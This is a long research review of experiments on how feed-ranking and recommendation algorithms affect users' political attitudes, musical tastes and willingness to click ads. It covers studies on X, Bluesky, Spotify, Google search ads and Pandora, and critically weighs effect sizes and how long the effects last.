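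The split is still reasonable. Switching the algorithm on and switching it off are different treatments, and the researchers recorded each person's starting feed before assigning a new one, so both comparisons remain randomized. Part of the registration is not public, so they may have planned the split from the start. The difference between the two effects is also unlikely to be chance alone. A rough calculation from the published estimates suggests that, if the effects were equal and opposite, an asymmetry this large would occur about 4 times in 1,000. But that calculation takes the split as given, and the result would be much more convincing if the public plan had included the split.

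Users chose their own starting feeds, which affects the interpretation of the results more than the estimates. Those who started on the chronological feed were slightly older, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each starting group to resemble the other and got similar results. They also used people's characteristics to predict who would have started on the chronological feed. The effects differed by actual starting feed but not significantly by predicted starting feed. These checks account only for characteristics the researchers measured. As they acknowledge, people who want more control over their feeds might both choose the chronological tab and react differently when they lose it.

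Dropouts are a smaller worry. About 18% of people who completed the first survey did not complete the second, and the rates were nearly equal in the two assigned feeds. The main results also held when the researchers calculated bounds that allow for selective dropout.

Nobody seems to have replicated the experiment. An exact replication is no longer possible, because X's ranking, ownership decisions and audience have changed since Twitter first ranked its feed, and the experiment covered only one summer. A new experiment with more users of the chronological feed and a split registered in advance would be the most useful check on whether switching the algorithm on and off has different effects.

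### Changed people or changed feeds

Even if the effect is real and lasts, it may not be a durable change in preferences, because the accounts people follow while the algorithm is on stay followed after it is switched off. Someone who used the algorithm for seven weeks and then switched it off would return to a different "Following" tab from the one she left. If her opinions didn't shift back, this could be because her preferences had changed or because the posts in her feed were still influencing her in the same direction.

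The follows seem to reflect tastes people already had, not a change in what they want. A Republican who follows a conservative activist may always have liked that kind of post and not known about the account. The pattern of follows points that way, since the ranking promoted activists on both sides and people added only the conservative ones. This doesn't rule out that reading those accounts later changes what people want.

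The attitudes are ambiguous too. Someone might rank crime as a higher priority because she cares more about it, or because her feed has convinced her that it is rising. Whether people found the investigations of Trump acceptable depends partly on what they believed about the investigations. Like Bea with her running videos, people who answered differently may have learned something without wanting anything new.

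An earlier experiment on Facebook gives more direct evidence that an effect can work through the accounts people follow. In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2021) randomly offered people subscriptions to conservative or liberal news outlets. On X, people chose whom to follow, so those who followed conservative activists may have differed from those who didn't. Levy's random offers avoid this problem. Once people had subscribed, the outlets' posts could keep appearing in their feeds without further intervention.

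The offers substantially changed the political slant of the news sites that people visited. News from the other side also made people less negative about the opposing party, but Levy found no evidence that the outlets' slant changed political opinions. On X, some opinions differed while feelings about the parties stayed the same. Both experiments showed that following an account can keep changing what someone sees, but they found different effects on opinions and feelings. This may be because Levy's outlets were news organizations, while the new follows on X were mostly of activists.

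Levy also found that Facebook's algorithm was less likely to show people posts from outlets they disagreed with, even outlets they had subscribed to. Following an account therefore doesn't guarantee that a user will see many of its posts in a ranked feed. It should influence users most reliably when the ranking favours the account or when the feed is unranked, as in X's "Following" tab.

An extension of the X experiment could test whether the algorithm changes users themselves or only the accounts they follow. Researchers would switch the algorithm on for some chronological users and then return them to the chronological feed. For a random half of these users, they would also restore the list of accounts followed at the start. If opinions drifted back only in that half, the new follows had been sustaining the effect. If both halves still differed from people who had never switched, the feed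 would have changed something in the users themselves, although researchers would need further tests to tell whether that was a belief or a want.

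## Experiments that re-rank feeds without the platform's help

The 2023 experiment on X could test only the two feeds that X offered. To test a ranking that no platform offers, researchers have to build it themselves and show it to people using a real social network. Several teams did this around the 2024 US election. Two of them made people slightly less hostile to the other party, but none appears to have checked whether the change lasted more than a day after feeds returned to normal.

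### Changing a feed on its way to the screen

Two of the experiments used a browser extension, a program participants install that can alter web pages as they load. When a participant opens X, the platform sends her browser a batch of ranked posts. The extension intercepts the batch and forwards the text to the researchers' server, where a model scores each post on a trait such as hostility towards a political party. The server sorts the posts by these scores and the extension displays them in the new order, within a few seconds. The control group's posts go through the same delay but keep their original order, so the delay can't explain any difference between the groups.

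Martin Saveski, who helped develop one of these tools, told Scientific American that previously only the platforms had this power over their algorithms. The extensions give researchers less control than a platform has. They don't work in phone apps, where people do most of their scrolling, and they can rearrange only the few dozen posts the platform has just sent, unless the researchers add posts from elsewhere.

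Bluesky, a smaller network that resembles X, lets anyone build a custom feed that users can make their default. Researchers can therefore re-rank feeds there without an extension.

### Raising and lowering hostile posts on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, targeted the posts that seemed most likely to make people dislike the other party. *Science* published a later version in 2025. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party, support for political violence or opposition to bipartisan cooperation, and gave the post one point for each attitude it expressed. Posts with at least four points counted as hostile, and these made up about 11% of what participants saw before the feeds changed.

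In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who already saw at least some politics on X completed the study. The researchers told them to use X every day and only through its website. After three days with normal feeds, the extension changed some people's feeds for seven days. In one experiment, with 727 people, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed. In a separate experiment, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that it had collected from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had its own control group.

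| Outcome (0 to 100 scales, 95% confidence intervals) | Hostile posts lowered | Hostile posts raised |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 (1.2 to 5.3) | −2.6 (−4.5 to −0.6) |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked the day after | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.1 (−7.7 to −2.4) | +5.1 (2.1 to 8.2) |
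| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.7 (−6.4 to −0.9) | +4.4 (1.0 to 7.8) |

The day-after results only just exclude zero, but the two experiments support each other. If neither change had any effect, both estimates would land this far from zero in the expected directions only about 3 times in 10,000. Participants probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since 74% said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience and others guessed at changes that hadn't happened.

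It is harder to explain why the two changes had similar effects. Participants saw 158 posts a day on average, about 17 of them hostile, so the 91% cut removed about 15 hostile posts a day, while the 23% increase added only about four. Perhaps a few extra hostile posts matter more than the absence of many familiar ones. The intervals are also wide enough that one effect could be four times as large as the other.

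Piccardi and colleagues took only one measurement after treatment ended, a survey the next day, and say they don't know whether the effects persist. They suggest that the emotional effects were short-lived, because that survey found no significant differences in emotion. This is weak evidence that the effects faded. The survey asked how often people had felt each emotion over the previous week, so people who had been angrier whenever they opened X should still have reported it. Its coarse five-point scale may have missed the difference.

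Changing the feeds had no detectable effect on time spent or on how often people liked and reposted things, so there was no clear sign that people who stopped seeing most hostile posts missed them.

### Five rankers on three platforms

The largest of these trials began as a competition in which Stray, Baker and colleagues (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026) invited other researchers to submit ranking algorithms that might improve relations between political opponents. The team tested three of the entries and two of their own algorithms on Facebook, X and Reddit.

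| Ranker | People | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | 1,312 | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | 1,400 | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content |
| Challenging Stereotypes | 1,391 | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions |
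| Diverse Approval | 1,433 | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value |
| Add News | 1,444 | Inserted news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics, matched to the user's interests |
| Control | 2,729 | Left the platform's ranking alone |

The second ranker's formula was roughly *bridging − ½ persuasion − ½ toxicity*, where "persuasion" covers rhetoric such as scapegoating and moral outrage. For example, a heated personal story might score 0.5 for bridging, 0.4 for persuasion and 0.6 for toxicity, while a dry explanation scores 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The first ranker would put the story on top, 0.5 to 0.4, but the second would put the explanation on top, since it gets 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.25 and the story gets 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.

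The trial ran from September 2024 to February 2025. Across all five rankers, affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD relative to the control group, measured by an index that combines feeling thermometers with questions about having friends in each party. On the thermometers alone, the gap between the parties narrowed by 1.5 points, partly because people warmed to the other party and partly because they cooled towards their own. Only Add News (0.044 SD) and Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic (0.042 SD) had significant effects individually, and the trial was too small to show that these two worked better than the rest.

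The change is very small, and two comparisons fairly describe its size. Stray and colleagues equate the 1.5 points with about two and a half years of the long-run rise in American polarization. By Allcott and colleagues' benchmark of 0.021 SD a year, the effect on the full index is equivalent to about 15 months.

There is some reason to doubt even that. The result was significant only at the 5% level, which implies an interval from just above zero to about 0.05 SD, and the researchers had registered ten main outcomes. If the rankers did nothing and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be about 40%. All five estimates pointed the same way, but they shared a control group. If that group happened to become a little more hostile for other reasons, every ranker would look effective. On the other hand, the team planned the pooled comparison in advance, and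 general trust in other people also rose, by 1.7 points out of 100.

*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, Stray's own account of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's results, contrasts them with the null results from Meta's 2020 experiments and suggests that the algorithms explain the difference. They may, but Meta's feed experiments couldn't rule out an effect this small, so the two sets of results don't conflict.

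The other effects were small too. Active time fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and rose by 19 seconds on X. The team doesn't know why X was different. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (0.038 SD), mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The team found no significant effects on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other party or support for political violence.

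Attrition was heavy. Of the 9,386 people in the analysis, 3,739 answered the final survey, although the dropout rate didn't differ detectably between groups.

That survey went out between 10 and 20 January 2025, when participants had been using the altered feeds for three to four months and still had them. The trial lasted six months, but it has no attitude data from the end of that period or from after the treatment ended. Stray nevertheless calls the effects of an algorithmic change "permanent, and potentially compounding". This seems to mean that a platform could leave the new ranking on indefinitely. That is true, and useful to a platform that wants calmer users, but it doesn't show that users would stay calmer if the old ranking came back.

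Stray and colleagues also suspect that the effects had levelled off by the final survey in January, because users tend to adjust to a platform's changes within about three months. In the simple model from the YouTube and Meta experiments, where a fraction *r* of the accumulated shift survives each week, the shift reaches *1 − rⁿ* of its eventual size after *n* weeks. To reach 90% within 14 weeks, *r* must be about 0.85, but then only 10% of the shift would be left 14 weeks after the old feed returned. If the effect instead compounds for years, it can't have levelled off by January. The three-month figure comes from how people adjust their use of a platform, and attitudes may change on a different schedule, so neither claim is secure.

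### Why ten days could do more than several months

Piccardi and colleagues changed feeds for one week and moved feeling-thermometer ratings by 2.1 to 2.5 points, while Stray and colleagues moved them by 1.5 points after changing feeds for months. The difference is larger than it looks, because the first figures cover only warmth towards the other party, whereas the 1.5 points also include people cooling towards their own.

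This may be partly luck. Piccardi and colleagues planned for a 95% chance of detecting an effect of about 2 points, but their final intervals imply that the chance was closer to 50%. The estimates may therefore be too high, as with the 2023 experiment on X, and an effect of 1 point is well within both intervals.

If the difference is real, the most obvious explanation is that Stray's participants received a smaller dose. Piccardi's participants had agreed to use X only in the browser, so the extension reached nearly everything they saw on X. Stray's participants only needed to do at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop computer. If a ranker removed 91% of the hostile posts from the desktop feeds of someone at that minimum, and her phone showed them at the usual rate, she would see only 0.3 × 91% = 27% fewer hostile posts overall. Two of the five rankers removed no posts. They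 moved posts by about 30% of the length of the batch, or 15 places in a batch of 50, so someone who scrolled through the whole batch would see the same posts in a different order.

The experiments also differed in which posts they targeted. Posts that express contempt for the other party bear directly on a question about how people feel towards that party, while a thoughtful comment about gardening, which a bridging classifier might promote, does not. Meta's experiments, which selected posts by date or source, were even less targeted. In the larger trial, moving toxic posts down and bridging posts up gave a significant result, but only moving bridging posts up did not. This is consistent with the type of content making a difference, but the gap between the two results could be due to chance.

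The surveys were also timed differently. Piccardi's participants answered within the feed, often right where a hostile post had just appeared or would have, and again a day after a week of daily use. A feeling that lasts a day or two would show up strongly in both of those surveys. Stray's participants answered at some point in a ten-day window, and light desktop users may not have seen an altered feed for several days. Participants had also had months to get used to the altered feed. However, Stray's team also asked questions in the feed once a week and found no significant effects, which they attribute to the low response rate. Timing probably explains less of the difference between the studies' results than dose does.

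If dose or content explains the gap, a strong treatment lasting months might have a large effect. If timing explains it, much of what Piccardi and colleagues measured was a passing mood.

### What users believe about other users

A feed could leave someone's own feelings alone and still change her idea of what everybody else feels. Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning Algorithms to Intervene on Social Norm Misperceptions During a National Election*, studied this on Bluesky over the eight weeks around the 2024 election. They randomly gave 2,000 users one of three custom feeds:

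- a chronological feed;
- an engagement-based feed, built to work roughly like those of X, Facebook and TikTok;
- a feed that Northwestern University (2026) describes under the name "diversified extremity", which reduced the influence of the politically extreme accounts that engagement ranking tends to amplify.

According to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), the third feed showed people fewer toxic and political posts than the engagement feed did, even though it didn't filter for hostility or balance left-wing and right-wing posts. After the election, people with the engagement feed saw 57% more political posts than people with the chronological one.

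The engagement feed also made people worse at judging what others thought. They overestimated how much partisans disliked each other and underestimated how acceptable others found toxic posts, even though they saw more of these posts. Brady guesses that toxic posts usually appear alongside objections, so readers conclude that their network disapproves.

Researchers can call a belief about a norm a misperception only if they know the actual norm. A referee made this point before the experiment began, in the published peer reviews. If the engagement feed raised people's estimate of how acceptable hostile posts are from 60 to 70 out of 100, and the true figure was 85, the feed would have made their estimate more accurate. Seeing more hostility might also raise the true figure by making people more tolerant of it. The surveys partly allow for this because they asked people both what they themselves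 found acceptable and what they thought others found acceptable.

These are changes in belief, which people could correct by learning what others really think. The surveys also asked how participants themselves felt about the other party, but only as an exploratory question. Another referee had warned that the planned sample of about 530 people per feed would be too small to detect a change in partisan animosity, because such effects had been small in earlier work.

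The researchers surveyed people at the start and then weekly while the feeds were running, but apparently did not follow up later. They promised to let participants keep the assigned feed after the experiment. Letting everyone try all three feeds and then recording who kept the assigned one would test what people want more directly than any of the attitude scales in these trials.

A laboratory-style experiment changed beliefs much faster. In *Simple Changes to Content Curation Algorithms Affect the Beliefs People Form*, Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2026) built a miniature social network around collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will respond to from other people's responses. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, 500 people responded to 72 posts on six topics, and then 1,000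 others stated their beliefs, read a feed of three posts and stated their beliefs again.

Readers found posts chosen for engagement interesting and insightful, but the posts tended to leave them with more polarized and less accurate beliefs, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form*. Choosing posts that different groups approved of brought people closer together on some topics but not others. Choosing posts that had moved earlier readers towards the truth improved accuracy on some topics, mainly on questions with a factual answer.

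This experiment cleanly demonstrates that ranking can affect what people believe. It provides almost no evidence about how long the effect lasts, because participants answered the second set of questions after a three-post feed. It also isn't evidence that their wants changed, since the groups read different arguments and so no longer had the same information.

The experiments also gave conflicting results on whether people like engagement ranking. Burton's readers thought well of the posts it chose, while Brady's users enjoyed Bluesky more with the diversified feed. Perhaps people judge three posts differently from an eight-week feed.

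### How much commercial ranking contributes

Piccardi and colleagues showed that removing hostile posts from X's ranked feed makes people warmer toward the other party. The effect of X's ranking depends on how many more hostile posts it shows than an unranked feed, which would also contain some from accounts people follow. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ranking had made people colder by the same amount.

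The audit of X by Morosini and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how switching to the chronological feed would affect warmth. Their automated accounts saw 32% more polarizing posts in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, so switching would remove 32 of every 132 such posts, or 24%. If removing 91% of hostile posts raises warmth by 2.1 points, and the effect is proportional, removing 24% would raise it by about 0.6 points. The experiment that added hostile posts suggests a much larger effect, because an increase of only 23% lowered warmth by 2.5 points. The two teams also defined their categories differently, so the range of about 0.6 to 2.5 points is only a rough guide.

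More direct comparisons support the lower end. Switching X's algorithm on in 2023 had no detectable effect on feelings about the parties over seven weeks. The experiment could probably have detected an effect of 2.5 points (roughly 0.1 SD), but not one of 0.6 points. Meta's chronological feed didn't detectably reduce polarization either, although on Facebook it contained much less uncivil content.

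Piccardi and colleagues also found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. An algorithm that learned from these users' clicks would be likely to show them more politics but less likely to favor the most hostile posts, which is another reason to expect a modest effect.

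## Tastes in music, films and shopping

Tastes in music, films and products are closer than political attitudes to the ordinary meaning of "what users want", and in some ways they are easier to test. Beliefs about the world and loyalty to a group affect almost every answer people give about politics, which makes it hard to isolate changes in what they want. People rarely feel disloyal for coming to like jazz. They also choose songs many times a day and can rate one seconds after hearing it. Researchers can give everybody much the same information about a song by playing it to them, which they can't do for an immigration policy.

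Most experiments on taste last a single session. Liang and Willemsen (2022) say in *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users’ music genre exploration behavior* that longer studies of recommenders are rare. Recent evidence on whether recommenders reinforce people's existing preferences is mixed and inconclusive, according to *Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences* (2025).

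### Ratings that move towards the prediction

Some recommenders display a predicted rating beside each item. In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley and colleagues (2003) asked people to rerate films they had already rated. With no prediction shown, their ratings were highly consistent. When they saw a "prediction" one point above or below their original rating, their new ratings tended to move in the same direction. This is an example of anchoring, in which people's judgements shift towards a number they saw beforehand.

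Those people were rating films from memory, and may have been unsure how much they had liked them. Adomavicius and colleagues (2013), in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, therefore tested people on something they had just watched. In their first experiment, 206 people saw the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it out of five stars. Most also saw a rating that a recommender had supposedly predicted for them, but the researchers had set it at either 1.5 or 4.5. People who saw no prediction gave the episode 3.22 stars on average.

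| Prediction shown | Before the episode | After the episode | Before the episode, from a system "in its early stages" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 stars | 3.48 | 3.43 | 3.08 |
| 1.5 stars | 2.78 | 2.88 | 2.83 |
| Difference | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

Seeing the number after the episode changed people's ratings nearly as much as seeing it beforehand, even though it came too late to make them enjoy watching the episode more. Most of the effect therefore probably arises when people decide what rating to give. The experiment had only about 30 people in each group, so it can't rule out that seeing the number in advance also affects enjoyment a little.

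When people heard that the system was still being developed, its predictions no longer had a significant effect. The researchers conclude that people respond to how reliable the recommender seems as well as to the number it gives. If so, people treat the prediction as information and weigh it by how much they trust the source. This is plausible, but in groups this small the drop from 0.70 to 0.25 could also be chance.

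In a second experiment, the researchers raised or lowered a working recommender's predictions by 1.5 stars, and the two groups' ratings differed by 0.52 stars. In a third experiment, which used jokes, the effect grew steadily with the size of the distortion. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, a 2022 review of this research by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, puts the average effect at about 0.35 stars for each star of distortion. The television experiments suggest a smaller effect of about 0.2 stars, since predictions three stars apart moved ratings by only 0.5 to 0.7 stars.

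The effect extends beyond how people use a rating scale. In another set of experiments that the review describes, people named their own price for digital songs. Each extra star in the predicted rating they were shown raised what they would pay by almost 20%, even though they had to sample the songs first. An economist might say that someone who will pay more for a song wants it more, and that nothing else needs explaining.

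But the higher price could come from a belief, just as Bea's interest in running videos came from a belief about her blood pressure. A buyer who trusts the system may take a high rating as evidence that she will come to like a song. To show that she already liked it more, researchers would have to remove the rating and ask her again later. According to the review, little research had examined whether the bias persists after a day, a week or a month.

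Anchoring also seems to depend on seeing an explicit rating. When the researchers showed people a list of top recommendations without ratings, they found no discernible bias in what people said about the items afterwards. Social media feeds generally don't show predicted ratings, so anchoring on predicted ratings can't explain much of their effect on users. But feeds often show how many people liked a post, which might have a similar effect, since average ratings from other users biased people about as much as personal predictions did.

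Where ratings do appear, they can distort the feedback that the recommender learns from. Suppose a viewer would have given a film 3 stars, but the system predicts 4. If her rating rises by 0.35 stars for each star of overprediction, she reports 3.35. The system's error then looks like 0.65 stars instead of 1, and her profile slightly overstates how much she liked the film. Adomavicius and colleagues call this "preference pollution". Like the accounts people followed on X, the false record can keep influencing what she sees, although her taste hasn't changed.

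### Several weeks of unfamiliar music

Longer trials come closer to testing taste itself. Liang and Willemsen recruited active Spotify users in early 2022 and asked each to pick a genre to explore for six weeks. The menu listed the genres furthest from a person's usual listening first, and classical was the most popular choice. The researchers then built a playlist from that genre, scoring each track as

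*score = w × (match with the listener's taste) + (1 − w) × (how typical the track is of the genre).*

The researchers randomly assigned people to a first playlist that gave matching their existing taste a weight of *w* = 0.8 or *w* = 0.2, with the remaining weight on how typical the music was of the genre. For example, a gentle piano piece might score 0.9 for matching a folk fan's taste and 0.3 for being typical of classical music, while a symphony scores 0.4 and 0.8. The piano piece would then rank higher at *w* = 0.8, by 0.78 to 0.48, and the symphony would rank higher at *w* = 0.2, by 0.72 to 0.42.

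In three later sessions, people could change *w* with a slider and get a new playlist. A week after the start, those who had received the more typical playlist set the slider about 0.08 lower than the others, roughly an eighth of the 0.6 gap between the two starting values. The effect faded in the later sessions, and both groups settled at an average setting of around 0.6.

The study also has a more direct measure of taste. Liang and Willemsen compared each person's most-played tracks on Spotify at the beginning and end, and found that they had moved "somewhat closer" to the chosen genre. This is the kind of change one would expect if people had acquired a new taste, and it comes from their ordinary listening accounts instead of a survey. There are several other explanations, though:

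- The researchers had saved the playlists to people's accounts and asked them to listen. Those plays may have counted towards the most-played tracks, in which case the measure partly records whether people did as they were asked.
- Every participant used the tool, so there was no comparison group, and people had picked a genre they were already curious about.
- Someone whose recent listening happened to be unusually far from classical music would tend to drift back towards it with no help from a recommender.
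- The last measurement came while people were still using the tool, with no washout period.

Participants were also losing interest by then. The share who said they had played their current playlist more than once fell from 86% for the first playlist to 55% for the third. Of the 338 people who completed the first two sessions, 251 completed all four.

Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2024) ran a study twice as long, giving 110 people in southern Europe daily recommendations of electronic music for 12 weeks. Most of them neither knew the genre well nor particularly liked it. The researchers varied how diverse the recommendations were and found that diversity helped make people more open to listening to the genre. They concluded that diversity "may be responsible for long-term impacts on listeners' attitudes".

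This result is more suggestive than the Spotify one because the participants began with little liking for the music, but it doesn't show what changed. "Electronic music" covers everything from ambient music to techno. Someone who thought it was all loud dance music may become more open to it after discovering that it includes things she already liked. Someone else might start to enjoy sounds that used to put her off. A question about openness can't distinguish these two people, but a rating of the same track before and after could, provided that familiarity with the track didn't account for the difference. The study also lasted only 12 weeks, which limits what "long-term" can mean.

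The systems in these trials were also built to move people away from their usual preferences, whereas commercial recommenders mostly serve those preferences. The trials may show that a recommender can broaden someone's taste when it is designed to, but they don't show that ordinary ones do. A system that keeps offering thrillers to a thriller fan might instead keep her from developing other tastes. Her answers would be the same before and after, so only a comparison group could reveal this effect.

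A more recent study of news, *More of the Same?* (Kasangu, Starke and Trattner, 2025), can't show whether feeds change people's interests, because it measured topic preferences twice before showing the feeds and not afterward. The 166 participants said which of 12 topics they liked, answered a second topic survey 48 hours later, and then saw a feed that was either close to their interests or far from them. Their preferences hadn't changed detectably between the surveys, which the paper offers as evidence on whether the feeds shifted people's interests. The result shows only that answers to such questions are fairly stable over two days, which is useful when planning a trial.

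### What narrower consumption can mean

Field studies of music and shopping are much larger, and mostly measure the diversity of what people consume. Kasangu and colleagues describe two experiments. In a field experiment on Spotify (Holtz and colleagues, 2020), recommendations that closely matched past consumption were linked to higher short-term engagement and a narrower range of content for the average person. In a randomized experiment across several product categories (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017), personalized recommendations reduced the overall diversity of sales, most strongly with collaborative filtering.

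A shop's sales can become less diverse while each customer's purchases become more varied. Suppose one customer buys only cookbooks and another only thrillers. If the shop recommends the same bestselling memoir to both and they buy it, each now reads two genres instead of one, but the shop's sales are more concentrated. Critics often cite falling sales diversity as evidence that recommenders make people's tastes narrower or more alike, but neither customer's taste needs to have changed here, since they may not have known the memoir existed.

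Comparing different ways of listening has a similar weakness. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) used Spotify's records to compare the music people found themselves with the music that algorithms recommended to them. Having data on both for the same listeners removes many differences between people, but not differences between occasions. Someone may let the algorithm choose while she is cooking and search for albums when she wants to concentrate. Her algorithmic listening could be narrower because of what she wanted at the time.

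A field experiment on MovieLens, a film recommendation site, examines why recommendations affect choices at all, which studies of diversity usually leave open. The plan by Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2021) randomizes which films each user is exposed to and which ones the site recommends to that user. Comparing films within the same person holds general taste constant.

Separating exposure from recommendation shows how much each increases viewing. Suppose that people watch 2% of the films a site doesn't show them, 3% of those it merely shows them, and 5% of those it recommends. Exposure would then account for one percentage point of the increase, because people can't choose a film they haven't thought of. Recommendation would account for the other two, probably because people take it as information that they will enjoy the film. Researchers can test that explanation by asking people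 how good they expect each film to be. Their answers would support it if recommending a film raises expectations and higher expectations predict viewing.

Menu and information together could explain the whole rise from 2% to 5% in this example, with no change in anyone's taste. They could also begin to change people's tastes, since people rarely acquire a taste for films they never see.

### How large the changes are and how long they last

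The anchoring effects are the best measured, and they are large. People shown high predictions rated the episode higher than people shown low ones, by 0.71 SD in one television experiment and 0.53 SD in the other (95% confidence intervals very roughly 0.2 to 1.2 and 0.1 to 0.9). By comparison, the political effects of switching on X's algorithm were about 0.12 SD, and those of re-ranking feeds for months were about 0.03 SD. But the television experiments compared predictions distorted upward with predictions distorted downward, and participants rated the episode straight after watching it. The results show that people's reports of what they like are easy to influence for a few minutes.

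Effects that last for weeks look smaller or are harder to interpret. The initial playlist in the Spotify trial affected people's settings a week later, but had no clear effect after that. The shift in their most-played tracks and the greater openness to electronic music more likely reflect a change in taste, and both seem believable, since people do come to like new kinds of music. Neither shows how much of the change was in taste, or that it would last several months without the recommendations.

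The trials are also too small to detect modest changes. With 110 people split into two equal groups and compared once, the confidence interval would extend about 0.37 SD on either side of the estimate. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.1 SD with the same design would take about 1,600 people per group. Many of the political experiments had more participants than that.

A music service could fairly easily run a trial of that size with a washout period. It would recommend an unfamiliar genre to a random half of its volunteers for three months, stop, and wait another three months before having all the volunteers choose from the same new, unlabelled tracks. Saved playlists, displayed ratings or the genre's reputation would be unlikely to explain any difference between the two groups' choices.

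## What platforms' own long-run tests say about engagement and user value

Large platforms run trials that last months or years and include far more people than any academic experiment. They mostly want to know whether users will keep returning and clicking on ads, so they measure behavior and seldom ask users what they want. Still, one Google trial comes closer than the experiments on feeds to showing that an optimized system changed its users in a way that lasted after the treatment ended.

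### Why a short test can favour a bad change

Platforms use A/B tests to decide what to launch, which give a new version of the product to one random group of users and the old version to another. These tests typically run for one or two weeks, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms.

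Suppose a new ranking shows more clickbait. It raises activity by 1% among the people who use the platform, but makes an extra 0.05% of them leave each week. After *n* weeks, total activity is *1.01 × 0.9995ⁿ* times what it would have been under the old ranking. That is nearly 1% higher after one week, about the same after 20 weeks and 1.6% lower after a year.

The one-week test would also miss the departures, because the true loss in that week is 0.04 percentage points. With a million users in each group and 80% of them active in a given week, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups extends about 0.11 points either side of the estimate.

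Early clicks can also come from confusion. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a test on msn.com in which a button that used to open Outlook.com opened a different mail app. The researchers believe people kept clicking because they expected Outlook.com, and stopped as they learned the button had changed. The team ended the test early to avoid annoying people further.

To detect slow effects, companies keep a holdout group, a random set of users who don't get the new features. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that Facebook runs thousands of tests a day, and that comparing its holdout group with everyone else measures the combined effect of all the changes over a longer period. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms often judge teams by such comparisons over 6 to 12 months.

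A holdout group shows the long-run effect of a product change, but it doesn't necessarily show that people themselves have changed. If the two groups still have different feeds when the company measures their behaviour, the feeds could explain the whole difference.

### What Google's users learned about ads

Google's researchers dealt with this problem by giving everyone the same ads at the end. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, wanted to know whether the ads people see on Google's search pages affect their willingness to click on later ones. The experiment had three stages:

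1. Both groups got the same ads, which let the researchers check that the groups behaved alike.
2. One group got different ads, usually for about three months. For example, it might see more of them, or ads that a different algorithm had chosen.
3. Both groups got the same ads again. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what people had experienced in stage 2.

Suppose people in the control group click on 3% of ads throughout, while people who see extra ads click on 2.5% in stage 2 and 2.8% in stage 3. Then 0.2 percentage points of the original 0.5-point gap reflect a change in the users. The other 0.3 points come from the ads themselves, perhaps because the extra ones were less relevant.

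To avoid waiting months for an answer, the researchers added a way to track the change as it happened. Each day, they showed the new ads to a fresh random set of users who had otherwise seen the normal ones, and compared them with users who had been seeing the new ads all along. Both groups saw the same kind of ads that day, but only the second group had had time to learn from them.

Across ten changes to the ads system, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level and then flattened out. The curves were roughly exponential, like those produced by the earlier model of political attitudes, in which a fixed fraction of the accumulated shift survives each week. This gives the model some support, but only for clicks on ads.

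People who had seen poor ads became less likely to click on ads, which the researchers call ads blindness, while people who had seen good ones became more likely to, which they call ads sightedness. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), the conference paper on the same research, describes ad quality as how relevant an ad was and how good a page it led to.

This is a clear case of a commercial system changing its users, and when it served them badly, they became more likely to ignore it. By Russell's argument, a system that maximizes clicks should make people click more reliably. Users who never click on ads are also predictable, but that doesn't help Google.

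It is less clear that anyone's wants changed. The groups had the same options in stage 3 but different information, because people who had clicked on many bad ads had learned that Google's ads tended to disappoint. They may have simply acted on that belief. Somebody who has stopped looking at ads for flights may want a cheap flight as much as ever. The change may also fade eventually, since people can learn from better ads during stage 3.

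The results may also be skewed because the researchers followed browsers through cookies, the small files that websites use to recognize them, and people who rarely delete cookies may be unusual. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that such a bias wouldn't explain why the quality of the ads predicts how people's behaviour changes, and that seems a good answer.

In 2011, Google used the results to change the auction that decides which ads appear, so that an ad's score took account of its long-run effect on users. The results also led Google to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which the researchers report was good for both users and the business.

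### How slowly people respond

Three months may be too short for some changes. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with almost 35 million listeners to Pandora, an internet radio service. For 21 months from June 2014, Pandora scheduled between three and six ad breaks an hour for nine groups, with one or two ads in each break. It couldn't fill every slot, and it changed the ads only in its mobile app, so the group averages ranged from 2.7 to 5.0 ads heard an hour.

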